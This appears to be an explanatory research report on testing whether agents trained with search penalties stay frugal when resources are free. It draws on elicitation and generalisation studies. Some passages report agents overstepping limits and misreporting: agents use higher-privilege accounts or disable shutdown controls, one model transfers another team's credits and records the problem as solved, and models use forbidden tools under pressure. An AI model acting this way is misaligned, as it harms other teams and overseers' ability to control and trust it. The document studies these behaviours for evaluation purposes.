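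Earlier training also made a later behaviour spread more widely. When the researchers first taught the model the goblin habit with no system prompt, then trained it under other prompts to praise users' answers to arithmetic questions, the gap between the rate of praise under the training prompt and the average rate elsewhere fell from 20.7 to 7.4 percentage points. This is a good reason to start all the agents from the same model.

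A marker in the prompt may only partly separate a model's long and short styles of answering. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on a mixture of long, reasoned answers and short, direct ones, with a different marker for each kind. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the model averaged 4,539 tokens with the reasoning marker and 2,971 with the direct-answer marker. A model trained only on direct answers averaged 430. The separation was sharper when the training data was larger, used different questions for the two modes or contained a larger share of direct answers, or when the model learned long reasoning first. These models learned from example answers, not penalties, but the result suggests that an agent trained in both penalised and unpenalised environments, each with its own marker, could use an intermediate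 amount of resources in both.

Later training can also move the boundary. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, took an 8-billion-parameter model that already had both modes and trained it in its direct-answer mode, rewarding only accuracy. On competition mathematics, its accuracy in that mode rose from 17% to 43%, and its average answer grew from about 2,700 tokens to 7,200, even though every prompt still contained the marker for direct answers. This is another reason for the company to run its free tests before any further training without a charge.

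### Training diversity in language-model agents

Recent work supports training in many environments, but most of it measures whether models solve new tasks, not how much they spend. *RLVE* (2025) describes four models trained on differently sized collections of reasoning environments. Larger collections consistently led to better results in 50 environments the models hadn't seen. More problems from the same environments weren't enough, even though a single environment could generate an unlimited number. This resembles the CoinRun result, where training on thousands of different levels didn't help until the coin's position also varied.

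Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained agents in one of four text environments and tested them in the other three. Adding a little irrelevant text to the agents' training observations made them more successful in the other environments. The company could do the same at almost no cost, and it would also make the budget line less conspicuous in the prompt.

The similarity between two environments was a poor guide to transfer. Agents trained on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, did better in a simulated science laboratory than agents trained on household tasks, which look much more like laboratory work. Transfer can also be negative. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that the score of 7-billion-parameter models on a shopping task dropped from 28.59 to 10.25 after they were trained only on BabyAI, the grid-world environment. A narrow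 agent could therefore spend differently in a new environment because it has become worse at the task, so the company needs to record accuracy alongside spending.

These results carry over to frugality only in part. In all three studies, solving the task counted in both training and testing, so the behaviour that training rewarded was also right in the test. When searches are free, searching less earns no reward and makes the agent get some answers wrong. A capable agent that generalises well might therefore work out that it should search more. Diverse training can plausibly stop an agent from relying on one tool name or sentence, but these studies don't show that it produces stable frugality.

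Lamb and colleagues provide the closest evidence on resource use. They charged agents in every training episode and varied only the size of the allowance. Agents trained at six allowances for steps or API calls kept to their budgets better than the control agent, including at allowances between those six and outside their range. Varying the number therefore taught the agents something more general than six separate rules. The researchers kept the wording of the budget text the same, so their results don't show what varying the other features would do.

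### Leaving one value out

A leave-one-out test checks whether an agent stays frugal when a surface feature takes a value that was never paired with a charge in training. Suppose the company has five document collections. It trains an agent on four, charging for searches in all of them, and tests it on the fifth without a charge. It repeats this until each collection has been left out once, which takes five penalty-trained agents and five controls. A single split could mislead because the collection left out might happen to resemble one used in training.

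The missing collection must not appear in training at all. If it appeared as a free environment, the reward would favour more searching there, and the collection would become a sign that searches are free. An agent that then made 20 searches in it would be doing what it was trained to do.

The same approach works for types of resource, where it gives more evidence about whether an agent would gather resources that nobody has thought to meter. The company could charge for searches, program runs and questions to a stronger model, and leave page downloads out of training. In the test, it would offer free downloads on tasks where they help. If the control agent makes 10 downloads and the penalty-trained agent makes 4, the restraint has spread to a resource the agent was never charged for. If both make 10, the penalty-trained agent's restraint may cover only the resources it was charged for in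 training.

Downloads must be unavailable during training, or the agent could learn to substitute them for searches. The test should also either avoid tasks where a download can replace a search or count both downloads and searches.

Lamb and colleagues trained a separate agent for each type of resource, so their experiments don't show whether an agent penalised for using two resources will also use a third sparingly. They suggest budgets that cover several resources at once as future work. Agents trained that way would be well suited to this test.

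### Moving away from training step by step

A graded test starts with the training environment and changes one more feature at each step. Nothing is charged at any step. In an invented example, the control agent makes 20 searches at every step.

| Environment, keeping all earlier changes | Agent with a gradual decline in restraint | Agent with a sharp drop in restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Same text as in training | 8 | 8 |
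| Budget line deleted | 10 | 8 |
| Search tool renamed | 12 | 8 |
| Results in a new layout | 14 | 19 |
| New task domain | 17 | 19 |

A gradual decline suggests that restraint depends on several cues, or on how closely the environment resembles training overall. Small departures from training then lead to small increases in spending, which gives the company some warning. A sharp drop suggests that the agent relies on one feature, here the layout of the results. A sharp drop is more worrying because the agent looks fully frugal until the change that removes its restraint.

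A sharp drop can also happen when the last of several interchangeable cues disappears. Perhaps the agent economises if it sees either the old tool name or the old layout. To check, the company can change only the layout from the training setup. If the agent goes back to 8 searches, the layout can't be the only cue. A gradual decline can also mislead, because the average number of searches would rise slowly even if the agent abandoned its restraint suddenly but at a different step on each question. Plotting each question separately would reveal this.

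Some earlier experiments used graded changes. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese placed at random within a region in the top right corner of a maze, and enlarged the region from one training run to the next. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but they still used location as a guide until the region was quite large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mapped where trained agents succeeded by testing them on 122 copies of one maze that differed only in where the cheese was. Agents whose training had included more levels with the cheese away from the corner succeeded in more places.

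The variations have to include the case that matters. Shah and colleagues gave a large language model ten worked examples of evaluating arithmetic expressions, each with exactly two unknown variables whose values the model had to request from the user. The model coped well with one unknown or three. With none, it still asked needless questions, such as "What's 6?", before answering. Testing only one and three unknowns would have suggested that the model asked only for what it needed. Likewise, an experimenter who wants to know how an agent behaves when page downloads are free has to test it with free downloads, and can't rely on a smooth trend across reworded budget lines.

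### The objection that some cue always remains

However many features the company varies, its training environments will still have something in common. They may all run on the same software, have answers that a program can check, or involve a tool that returns text. A policy that economises only where those shared features are present would earn the same reward in training as one that economises everywhere. More variation would rule out some of these policies but could never rule out all of them.

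This objection is logically correct, so no experiment can establish frugality in every possible environment. But policies that earn equal reward aren't necessarily equally likely to emerge from training. In the CoinRun experiments with randomly placed coins, an agent could have learned to chase coins in the levels it had practised and run right in all others. Instead, the agents did much better at getting coins in new levels too. Leave-one-out tests show whether something similar has happened with frugality. If an agent sparingly uses a resource it was never penalised for using, in an interface it has never seen, its restraint can't depend on the familiar resource or interface.

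The company can also quantify its uncertainty if it specifies the range of environments it means. Suppose it randomly draws 60 test environments from that range where nothing is charged, and the agent stays frugal in all of them. If the agent overspent in 5% of the range, the chance of this result would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The company could therefore be about 95% confident that the agent overspends in less than 5% of the range. The calculation doesn't apply outside the range, including to any situation the company didn't think of.

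Searching for failures is more demanding than sampling at random. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested training methods that look for levels with high regret, where the agent earns much less than the best possible policy would, and train on them more often. In one of the maze games, these methods worked when only 1% of the original levels could expose the wrong goal, whereas ordinary training needed about 10%. They did less well when such levels were rarer or when the program estimated regret badly.

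A similar program could alter the research agent's charged environments and look for versions in which it overspends. Deleting the budget line would expose the conditional policy, which loses 0.19 per question in a charged environment without that line. The program would have to exclude free environments from its search, because the constant policy falls short by 0.05 per question in them, so the program would select them and train the agent to spend more.

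## Separating restraint from inability to spend more

Low spending counts as restraint only if the agent could have spent more. A penalty-trained research agent that makes 9 searches per question in the free environment has a retention ratio of 0.92, but it may stop at 9 because it can't make a useful tenth search.

Restraint and inability lead to different predictions. An agent that searched little because it lacked the skill may start searching as much as the control agent if the company later gives it a better search tool or extra training. Its earlier low spending would not have predicted this change.

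### What penalised training can damage

The penalty-trained agent usually stopped after about 8 searches in training, so it had little practice with runs of 15. As a result, it could be worse at following a long plan, using each search's results to choose the next query over many steps, and recovering from a query that finds nothing.

Agents need practice to use tools well. *Learning When Not to Act* reports that a 7-billion-parameter model solved 90.2% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, without tools, but only 64.6% when prompted to use them. After reinforcement learning with tools, it solved 90.8%. It averaged 1.08 tool calls per problem, the same as before training, so the number of calls did not reflect the improvement. A penalty that drives an agent away from its tools early in training would deprive it of this practice.

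Some penalties do less harm because they are smaller on hard questions. The method in the same paper multiplies the reward for a correct answer by d + (1 − d)ε, where d is the share of attempts at the question that fail. ε shrinks from 1 towards 0 as an attempt makes more tool calls than the correct attempt with the fewest. When ε is 0.5, a correct attempt keeps 94% of its reward on a question that 2 of 16 attempts solve, and 56% on one that 14 of 16 solve. An agent trained this way can still practise long searches on hard questions.

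Tool use can also collapse without a penalty. *ParaVT* (2026), a paper on video-analysis models that use tools, reports that in one training run without penalties, the average number of tool calls fell from 2.5 to zero by the seventh step. Once an agent stops making calls, training has no successful calls to reinforce, so the skill may not return.

How much a model loses seems to depend on how familiar it already was with the tool. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) compares two models that can crop and enlarge parts of an image. After training without the tool, Qwen2.5-VL almost stopped calling it, even on questions the model got wrong without cropping. It made fewer harmful calls mainly because it made fewer calls overall. Qwen3-VL, which was already familiar with cropping, behaved similarly however the researchers trained it. The company should therefore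 test the starting model's search skills as well.

It can test each of the three skills directly:

- Long plans: give the agent a list of 20 searches to carry out and combine.
- Multi-step tool use: set a trail of 15 documents, each naming the next one to look up.
- Error recovery: make the first three reasonable queries return nothing, then check whether the agent finds a wording that works.

If the penalty-trained agent does about as well as the control agent, it is less likely to be stopping at 9 searches because it lost the skill to do more. But an agent might be able to carry out a list of 20 searches and still be unable to devise such a list itself, so the company also has to test whether the agent can search longer on ordinary questions.

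### Four strengths of elicitation

Elicitation means instructing, permitting or briefly training an agent to do something to see whether it can. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes it as a way to avoid underestimating what models can do, with methods ranging from careful prompts to external tools. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes prompting a model from fine-tuning it on the task. The company can move from prompting to fine-tuning in four steps, using fresh copies of the agent and new questions at each step.

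| Method | Example | If the agent now makes about 20 useful searches | If it still makes about 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | "You may search as often as you like." | It could already search more | Little follows, since nobody asked it to search more |
| Instruction | "Make every search that could improve the answer." | It could already search more | Inability is more likely, unless the agent ignored the instruction |
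| Worked examples | Records of two long, successful runs on other questions | It can search more after seeing how | Inability is more likely still |
| Brief retraining | Fine-tuning on a few dozen long runs | The skill was within reach, but may be new | Strong evidence of inability, if the same retraining works on other agents |

A weak method is more informative when it succeeds, because it gives the agent little help, and a strong one when it fails.

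In the running example, the company tells the agent to make every search that could improve the answer. If the agent then makes 19 searches and its accuracy rises from 81% to 85%, it could have searched more all along, though it may have seen no reason to. If it manages only 10, inability is the better explanation for its earlier low count.

The extra searches have to be useful. An agent could reach 19 searches by repeatedly rewording one query and still get 81% of questions right. It would follow the instruction without showing that it can search well for longer. The control agent needs the same instruction because some questions may have little more to find. If the control agent goes from 20 searches to 21 and stays at 85%, the penalty-trained agent's 19 searches nearly match the control agent's 21.

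A short instruction is sometimes enough to make an agent do more work, as it was for the length-penalised model that had begun to skim texts for spelling errors. If an agent keeps answering early despite the instruction, the company's software can withhold the answer and tell the agent to keep working. The agent then no longer decides when to stop, so the test depends more on whether it can keep doing useful work.

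The longest unprompted runs are also worth checking first. If the agent averages 9 searches but makes 18 useful ones in one run out of fifty, it can search at length on at least some questions. Elicited runs should not count towards the retention ratio, because they measure what the agent can do when pushed rather than what it does unprompted.

### When retraining teaches a skill

Suppose the agent makes 10 searches when instructed, and the company then fine-tunes it on 500 of the control agent's runs. If it now makes 19 useful searches, it may already have had the skill or may have learned it from the examples. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself. Reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its starting point may only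 make existing behaviour more common.

As Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, a hidden ability and a missing one can look identical before training. They propose measuring how much generalisable information the model absorbs from the training examples:

excess description length = sum over examples of (loss on the example before training on it − final model's average loss on new examples)

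Loss, measured in bits, is lower when the model gives the correct output a higher probability. Suppose a model's losses on four successive examples are 5, 2, 1 and 1 bits, and the final model averages 1 bit on new examples. Subtracting that average from each loss and adding the results gives 4 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 5 bits. A large improvement from so little information suggests that the model already had most of the ability.

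*Bits That Count* applies this measure to several model families and to tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and multi-step reasoning. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large part of a model's maximum performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits the number of parameters that training can change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

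The company could therefore retrain separate copies of the agent on 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 long runs. If the agent goes from 10 useful searches to 18 after only 4 runs, it probably had the skill already. If it makes 11 after 4 runs, 13 after 64 and 18 only after 256, the retraining is probably teaching it the skill. There is no sharp boundary between these cases, since even one long run might teach an agent a simple rule such as "reword a query that finds nothing". Donoway and colleagues use toy models to show that a single example can reveal a lot about an underlying rule, and that some early gains come only from learning the output format.

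Retraining can also damage the skill the company is trying to find. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) compares two ways of training a model on physics problems. Fine-tuning on example solutions cut average backtracking from 24.2 to 14.4, with drops in both correct and incorrect attempts. Reinforcement learning left the overall amount almost unchanged but shifted it towards problems the model could solve. An agent that still makes 10 searches after fine-tuning might have become worse at correcting its mistakes. The company can check by giving the control agent the same retraining. If the control agent drops from 20 searches to 14, the retraining itself caused the drop.

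### Competence tests in EconEvals

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) require a competence test before they interpret a model's tendencies in economic decisions. In one experiment, a model assigned four workers to tasks over 30 rounds. Giving the largest tasks to the most productive workers raised the company's revenue but made pay unequal. Equalising pay reduced revenue to roughly 30% below its maximum.

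In the main test, the researchers told the model to maximise revenue and minimise differences in pay, without specifying how to balance the two. A score of 1 means it favoured revenue and a score of 0 means it favoured equal pay. They tested competence by giving the model the same task twice more, once with only the revenue goal and once with only the equal-pay goal. They measured how close it came to the best possible result each time and averaged the two measurements.

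Fifteen of the sixteen models scored at least 0.92 for competence on this task, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.71. Its tendency score of 0.33 could mean that it leaned towards equality, or that it handled the assignments badly. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a tendency score of 0.69 and a competence score of 0.98, so its lean towards revenue was much more likely to be deliberate.

A competent agent can still show a tendency inconsistently from run to run. Claude 4.1 Opus scored 0.97 for competence and averaged 0.19 for tendency, but every run's tendency score was either below 0.4 or above 0.8. Fish and colleagues therefore also report a reliability score, which is 1 minus the standard deviation between runs. The company should also run each question several times, because an agent that averages 9 searches might make 5 in most runs and 20 in the rest.

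The research agent's competence test would use the same questions and tools, with accuracy as the only goal. In a second test, both agents would be told to use as few searches as possible without losing much accuracy. This would check whether the control agent can limit its searches as well as the penalty-trained one.

An agent can fail such a test because it doesn't follow the instruction. In slides for an earlier version of *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025) report that o3-mini tried few different plans in a purchasing task, although its prompt asked for extensive exploration. In one run, it wrote in its notes that its first seven attempts had found the best result, but its final score was only 18% of the optimum. In the 2026 version, newer reasoning models explored more, but how much a model explored was not clearly related to how well it scored. An agent that makes only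 10 searches when told to make more might therefore be wrongly satisfied with what it has found.

### Tendencies that help only within a band

Too much frugality lowers accuracy, and so does too little skill. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, model the difference. In the standard model, more ability always raises the chance of success:

chance of success = σ(a(θ − b))

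Here σ is the sigmoid function, θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a controls how steeply the chance rises. For a tendency, success depends on staying within a band:

chance of success = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band, and A is a scaling factor that makes the chance 1 in the middle of the band. The first sigmoid is small when the tendency is too weak, and the second is small when the tendency is too strong. If there is no upper limit, the second sigmoid equals 1 and the formula reduces to the one for ability.

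Suppose a frugality scale runs from −3 (very wasteful) to 3 (very frugal), and a question has a band from −2 to 1. The researchers' full formula also makes the curve steeper for narrow bands. With the parameter *a* set to 1, it gives a success rate of 100% at −0.5, about 55% at 1 and 14% at 2. An agent at 2 would fail most such questions, however skilled it was.

The width of the band depends on how much the model loses by following the tendency. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a model that likes red and has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to cause a mistake. With $200 in the blue pot, the model can prefer red much more strongly and still choose correctly. Similarly, a model can be much more frugal on a question that takes 3 searches than on one that takes 15 and still answer correctly.

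To measure a tendency this way, an experimenter has to keep ability from limiting the results. The researchers wrote about 250 easy multiple-choice questions for each of four tendencies, including risk aversion and answering beyond one's knowledge. When they used system prompts to push twelve models towards one extreme or the other, the measured tendency correlated with the push at 0.9 or more in most cases.

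The company can also write easy questions to test frugality. It might ask how many of 20 boxes in the archive contain a letter about a flood, when one obvious search is enough to check each box. An agent that stops early will probably get the count wrong. If it stops after 9 boxes, lack of search skill is probably not the reason. If it checks all 20, it can sustain a long series of searches, though it may still lack the skill for harder questions.

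Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested whether tendencies help predict performance on tasks outside their own question sets. For each of twelve models, they trained a program to predict which questions the model would get right, using ratings of the abilities each question requires. They then added ratings of three tendencies. They measured the program's success by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. On benchmarks not used in training, the extra ratings raised AUROC by an average of 0.019 (p = 0.0068), with gains for ten of the twelve models. On new questions from benchmarks that were used in training, the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be chance. This is modest evidence that tendencies matter in addition to ability, but frugality was not one of the three tested.

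### Losing track of spending

An agent that intends to economise also has to keep track of the resources it uses. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this skill separately from task completion. They let five models work without a budget limit in four environments, including web-style search and software repair. They then replayed each run, one turn at a time, to the model that had produced it. At each turn, the model had to estimate a range for the resources it would still need, or declare the task impossible.

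An agent can be good at its tasks and still predict its own spending poorly. Task success correlated only weakly with how well agents estimated their remaining cost and how well they predicted whether they would succeed, at about 0.35 for each. In the search environment, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 75.8% of tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 71.1%, but the true remaining cost fell inside the range Opus predicted only 23.1% of the time, compared with 36.5% for Sonnet.

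In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. On runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. An agent that always thinks two more searches will be enough may spend far more than it intended and look wasteful. During successful runs, the models wrongly predicted that the task was impossible between 2.2% and 6.6% of the time. An agent that acted on such a prediction would stop early, which can look like frugality.

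Miscounting can have the same effects. An agent that aims for 20 searches but believes it has reached 20 after 9 would seem frugal. One that aims for 8 but loses count might make 14, and so seem to have stopped economising when it was still trying to. This matters especially when the free environment no longer shows the running count that the agent had in training.

The company can pause the run after the ninth search and ask a copy of the agent how many searches it has made and how many more it expects to need. If it answers "about 20" to the first question, that would suggest it is miscounting. The company could also restore a plain count for both agents, but the penalty-trained agent might treat the count as a sign of a charge.

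Training can improve an agent's estimates of its spending, but some parts of the estimate improve more than others. In a box-pushing puzzle, Lin and colleagues used fine-tuning to raise a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at predicting success from 25.5% to about 90%. They interpret this as bringing out an ability the model already had, though the model may also have learned how often attempts at that puzzle fail. Its ranges for the remaining cost contained the true value 10.5% of the time before training and 47% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. When the researchers moved trained models between the puzzle and the search task, the models kept only 17% to 36% of the score they had reached on their training task. The company therefore has to check how well the agent tracks its spending in each new free environment, even if it tracked spending accurately in training.

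## Separating restraint from seeing no use for more resources

An agent may be able to carry out a long series of searches without knowing that the extra ones would help. Suppose elicitation has shown that the penalty-trained research agent, which makes 9 searches per question in the free environment, can make 19 useful ones. It may have skipped the other ten to save resources, or because it expected them to find nothing. In the second case, it may start searching more as soon as it learns of a use for the extra searches, and the company would have had no warning from its earlier low search count.

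### Telling some agents about a costlier strategy

To find out what the agent would do if it knew a use for more searches, the company needs a strategy that uses more searches and gets better results. It can look for one in the control agent's longest successful runs. Suppose these show the control agent trying several spellings of each name, because the clerks who wrote the documents spelled names inconsistently and the search tool matches only exact spellings. Trying the other spellings takes about ten searches. The company instructs both agents to follow this strategy on new questions and checks that both get more answers right. If the penalty-trained agent can't carry it out, it lacks the skill, and telling it about the strategy won't help.

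The company then runs the free environment with this note in a random half of the prompts: "The search tool matches exact spellings only. A name's other spellings often lead to more documents." The note states only a fact, so the agent still decides whether to try other spellings. It doesn't include an instruction to try every spelling, because that would test obedience, or any mention of cost, because that could act as a cue.

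The table shows three possible results. In each, the control agent makes 20 searches with or without the note, because it already uses the strategy. The charged saving is 12 searches, as before.

| Penalty-trained agent's searches without the note | With the note | Retention ratio without the note | With the note | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 19 | 0.92 | 0.08 | It hadn't known that more searches would help |
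| 9 | 14 | 0.92 | 0.50 | Partly ignorance, partly restraint |
| 9 | 10 | 0.92 | 0.83 | Restraint, if it understood and believed the note |

Without the note, all three agents look equally frugal.

An agent might also run more searches just because the note mentions other spellings. To check, the company can build a second version of the archive whose search tool automatically matches every spelling of a name, with a note explaining that searching for other spellings will return the same documents. Both notes mention the same extra searches, but the searches are useful only in the original archive. If the penalty-trained agent makes 19 searches with either note, it is probably following a hint, and the count is weak evidence of how valuable it thought the searches were.

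### Options that agents see and ignore

Leaving the strategy in a help file for the agent to find may not be enough. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions in the environments of three benchmarks and recorded how often agents saw them and how often they used them. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. Three models saw it in 79 to 81% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37 to 50%. In AppWorld, the help text listed a command described as returning the complete solution to the task. The models saw this description in over 90% of attempts but used the command in under 7%.

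The planted solutions would have saved the agents work, so frugality doesn't explain why the agents ignored them. A judge model read the agents' reasoning in the three turns after each sighting and found no case in which an agent avoided the solution as a suspected trap. When gpt-oss-120b ignored the file on Terminal-Bench, its reasoning didn't mention the file in half the cases, and mentioned it without planning to look at it in another 45%. On SWE-bench Verified, the reasoning didn't mention it in 97% of cases. The judge couldn't detect reasons that the agents didn't write down, but these cases show that an agent can see an option without seriously considering it.

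More direct prompts made gpt-oss-120b more likely to use the planted file on Terminal-Bench. It used the file in 37% of runs at first, in 53% when the researchers sent a message after it first saw the file asking whether anything it had observed could be relevant, and in 95% when the task prompt told it to find the file and run it. The company should therefore put its note in the task prompt, where the agent is less likely to overlook it, and check whether the agent considers the note in its reasoning. After each run, it can also ask a copy of the agent whether other spellings would have led to more documents. If the copy doesn't know, the agent's low spending is weak evidence of restraint.

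Two other results affect how the company should train its agents. Lowering gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort setting from high to low cut its use of the planted file from 37% to 11%. Training with a penalty on reasoning tokens might have a similar effect, and an agent that overlooks options because it reasons less could look frugal with its tools. Narrow training also seemed to reduce use of planted options. In AppWorld, a model fine-tuned only on AppWorld tasks used the planted command in 3.7% of runs, compared with 6.3% for one fine-tuned on a broader range of terminal tasks. Neither model was fine-tuned with a cost penalty, so a similar gap could appear between a penalty-trained agent and a control agent if their training tasks differed.

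### Larger allowances and better plans

An agent can also leave most of a large allowance unused because it fails to find a use for it. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied how many searches web-search agents could run and how many pages they could open. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 hard web-research questions.

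| Set-up | Allowance per tool | Searches per question | Questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 30 | 13.8 | 10.5% |
| Standard agent | 100 | 14.2 | 12.6% |
| With a running count and advice on using it | 10 | 8.5 | 12.8% |
| Full BATS system | 100 | 87.3 | 24.6% |

Raising the search allowance from 30 to 100 hardly changed how much the standard agent searched, and its accuracy rose by only about two percentage points. The researchers report that it stopped because it judged that it had a good enough answer or was stuck. It left about 86 of its 100 searches unused, so counting unused searches alone would have made it look very frugal.

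With an allowance of 100, showing the agent a running count of its budget, along with advice on how to use it, raised accuracy from 12.6% to 14.6%. The advice was to make several varied queries while plenty of budget remained and a single focused one when little was left, so the gain may not have come from the count alone.

BATS (Budget Aware Test-time Scaling) adds planning and verification. The agent sorts the clues in a question into those that can suggest answers and those better suited to checking them, and keeps a branching checklist of what it has tried. When it proposes an answer, a separate step checks the answer against every clue and decides whether to accept it, continue, or change direction. When the researchers stopped each run at the first verified answer, accuracy was 18.7% with both additions and 14.6% without them. The full system keeps making new attempts until it runs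 out of searches or page visits, so much of the increase to 87 searches came from the software rather than the model. The extra searches were still useful once the agent had a better way to organise them.

A larger allowance helps an agent that keeps running into its limit. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding agent allowed 50 tool calls used 46 on average and solved 36.8% of tasks. When allowed 70, it used 54 and solved 63.0%. The company should therefore check whether the agent has a plan for using its remaining searches before interpreting unused ones as restraint.

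Liu and colleagues didn't test penalty-trained agents. The company could give both agents their checklist and clue-by-clue verification in its free environment, without the budget figures. If the penalty-trained agent's searches then rose to the control agent's level, poor planning would probably explain its earlier low count.

### Measuring the benefit an agent gives up

Once an agent knows about a useful strategy, the company can measure the agent's restraint by how much benefit it passes up. The company can prepare several versions of the archive in which trying other spellings always takes ten searches but raises the chance of a right answer by a different amount, which the note states accurately. It then records how often each agent tries other spellings. In this invented example, two penalty-trained agents respond very differently.

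| Gain from ten more searches | Control agent uses the strategy | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 points | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 20 points | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| 40 points | 100% | 95% | 5% |

Agent A uses the strategy half the time when the gain is 20 points. In training, the penalty for ten searches would have been 10 × 0.02 = 0.20, exactly the reward for a 20-point gain, so the agent is behaving as if that penalty still applied. When the gain is 10 points, it skips the strategy on 90% of questions, giving up an average of 9 points of accuracy, compared with 1 point for the control agent.

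Agent B passes up even a 40-point gain, although in training that gain would have far exceeded the penalty for ten searches. It may be averse to long searches in general, or it may not have believed the note. In either case, it would be wrong to call it simply more frugal than agent A.

Dividing the stated gain at which an agent uses the strategy half the time by the strategy's 10 searches implies how much gain the agent requires per search. This is 0.20/10 = 0.02 for agent A and 0.02/10 = 0.002 for the control agent. These figures are easier to compare across environments than search counts, which depend on how many useful searches each environment offers. But the company has to check that the agents can carry out the strategy equally well, since an agent that does it poorly would gain less than the note stated.

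### Useful, permitted and forbidden shortcuts

*Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' study of office computing tasks, varied usefulness in a similar way. Each of its seven tasks has an official procedure and a shortcut. In three of them, the agent can cover a cloud-budget shortfall by moving another team's credits, submit a computing job through an account with higher privileges, or save a training run by disabling the controls that would shut it down. The shortcuts in the other four use a restricted reserve in a token ledger, a maintenance override, the shutdown controls of a virtual machine, and hidden notes for later sessions.

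The researchers ran ten models three times on each task in each of eight variants, for 210 runs per variant and 1,680 in all. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The counts for each variant can be calculated from this total and the differences the researchers report.

| Rule on the shortcut | Official route | What else changed | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|---|---|
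| Forbidden | Open | Nothing (baseline) | 4 (1.9%) |
| Forbidden | Open | Monitoring | 6 (2.9%) |
| Vague | Open | Nothing | 14 (6.7%) |
| Forbidden | Open | Critical stakes | 4 (1.9%) |
| Forbidden | Open | Critical stakes and existential framing | 3 (1.4%) |
| Permitted | Open | Nothing | 17 (8.1%) |
| Permitted | Open | The shortcut doesn't help | 1 (0.5%) |
| Forbidden | Blocked | Nothing | 37 (17.6%) |

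Comparing the two variants that permit the shortcut isolates the effect of its usefulness. In both, the official route is open and the stakes are the same. Because the shortcut is allowed, reluctance to break a rule can't explain why the count fell from 17 to 1 when the shortcut stopped helping. The evidence is limited because the counts are small, two Gemini models account for 57 of the 86 cases, and three of the seven tasks account for 73.

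Even when the shortcut was permitted and useful, the models did not use it in 92% of runs. This is weak evidence of restraint, because they rarely needed the shortcut. Across the variants with an open official route, they completed 98.9% of valid runs. The company's free test has the same weakness if the agent can get most answers right with 9 searches.

Blocking the official route raised shortcut use by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline, by far the largest effect. It also put agents that refused the shortcut at a disadvantage, as the task completion rate fell to 12.0%. In one pair of runs, both agents were 500 credits short after trying the official steps. GLM-5.1 transferred another team's credits and recorded the problem as solved. GPT-5.5 gave up that benefit, reporting the shortfall and leaving the task unfinished.

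GPT-5.5's refusal still isn't evidence of frugality, because the transfer was against the rules and would have taken credits from another team. Using free resources breaks no rule and harms nobody. An agent could make fifty free searches per question without ever touching another team's credits, or make very few searches and break rules to avoid making more. The variant in which the action is permitted and useful is closer to free use, but the owner of a shutdown control may still value it even after permitting the agent to disable it. A frugality test needs to compare how agents treat useful and useless resources when using either breaks no rule.

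Pressure can also change behaviour. In *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), an agent has a safe tool that always returns an error and a forbidden tool that works. In each of 5,874 scenarios, it receives up to twelve increasingly urgent messages about matters such as deadlines, money or a shortage of computing resources. By the highest level of pressure, the models had used the forbidden tool in an average of 46.9% of scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had done so in 79.0%. Without pressure, OpenAI's o3 used it in about 2.2%. The score at the highest level counts any earlier use, so some of the increase may come from repeated failures and extra opportunities.

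By contrast, critical stakes made no difference in *Instrumental Choices*, perhaps because the official route was still open. A frugality test could therefore add urgent messages to some free runs where 9 searches are clearly not enough. An agent that holds back on routine questions may stop holding back when it is failing and someone is demanding an answer.

### Strategies that agents never discover

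An agent may know of no use for more searches because the penalty kept it from learning one. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in the agent's attempts, and new strategies often work badly at first, so a penalty on searches can lead the agent to abandon a search-heavy strategy before learning to use it well.

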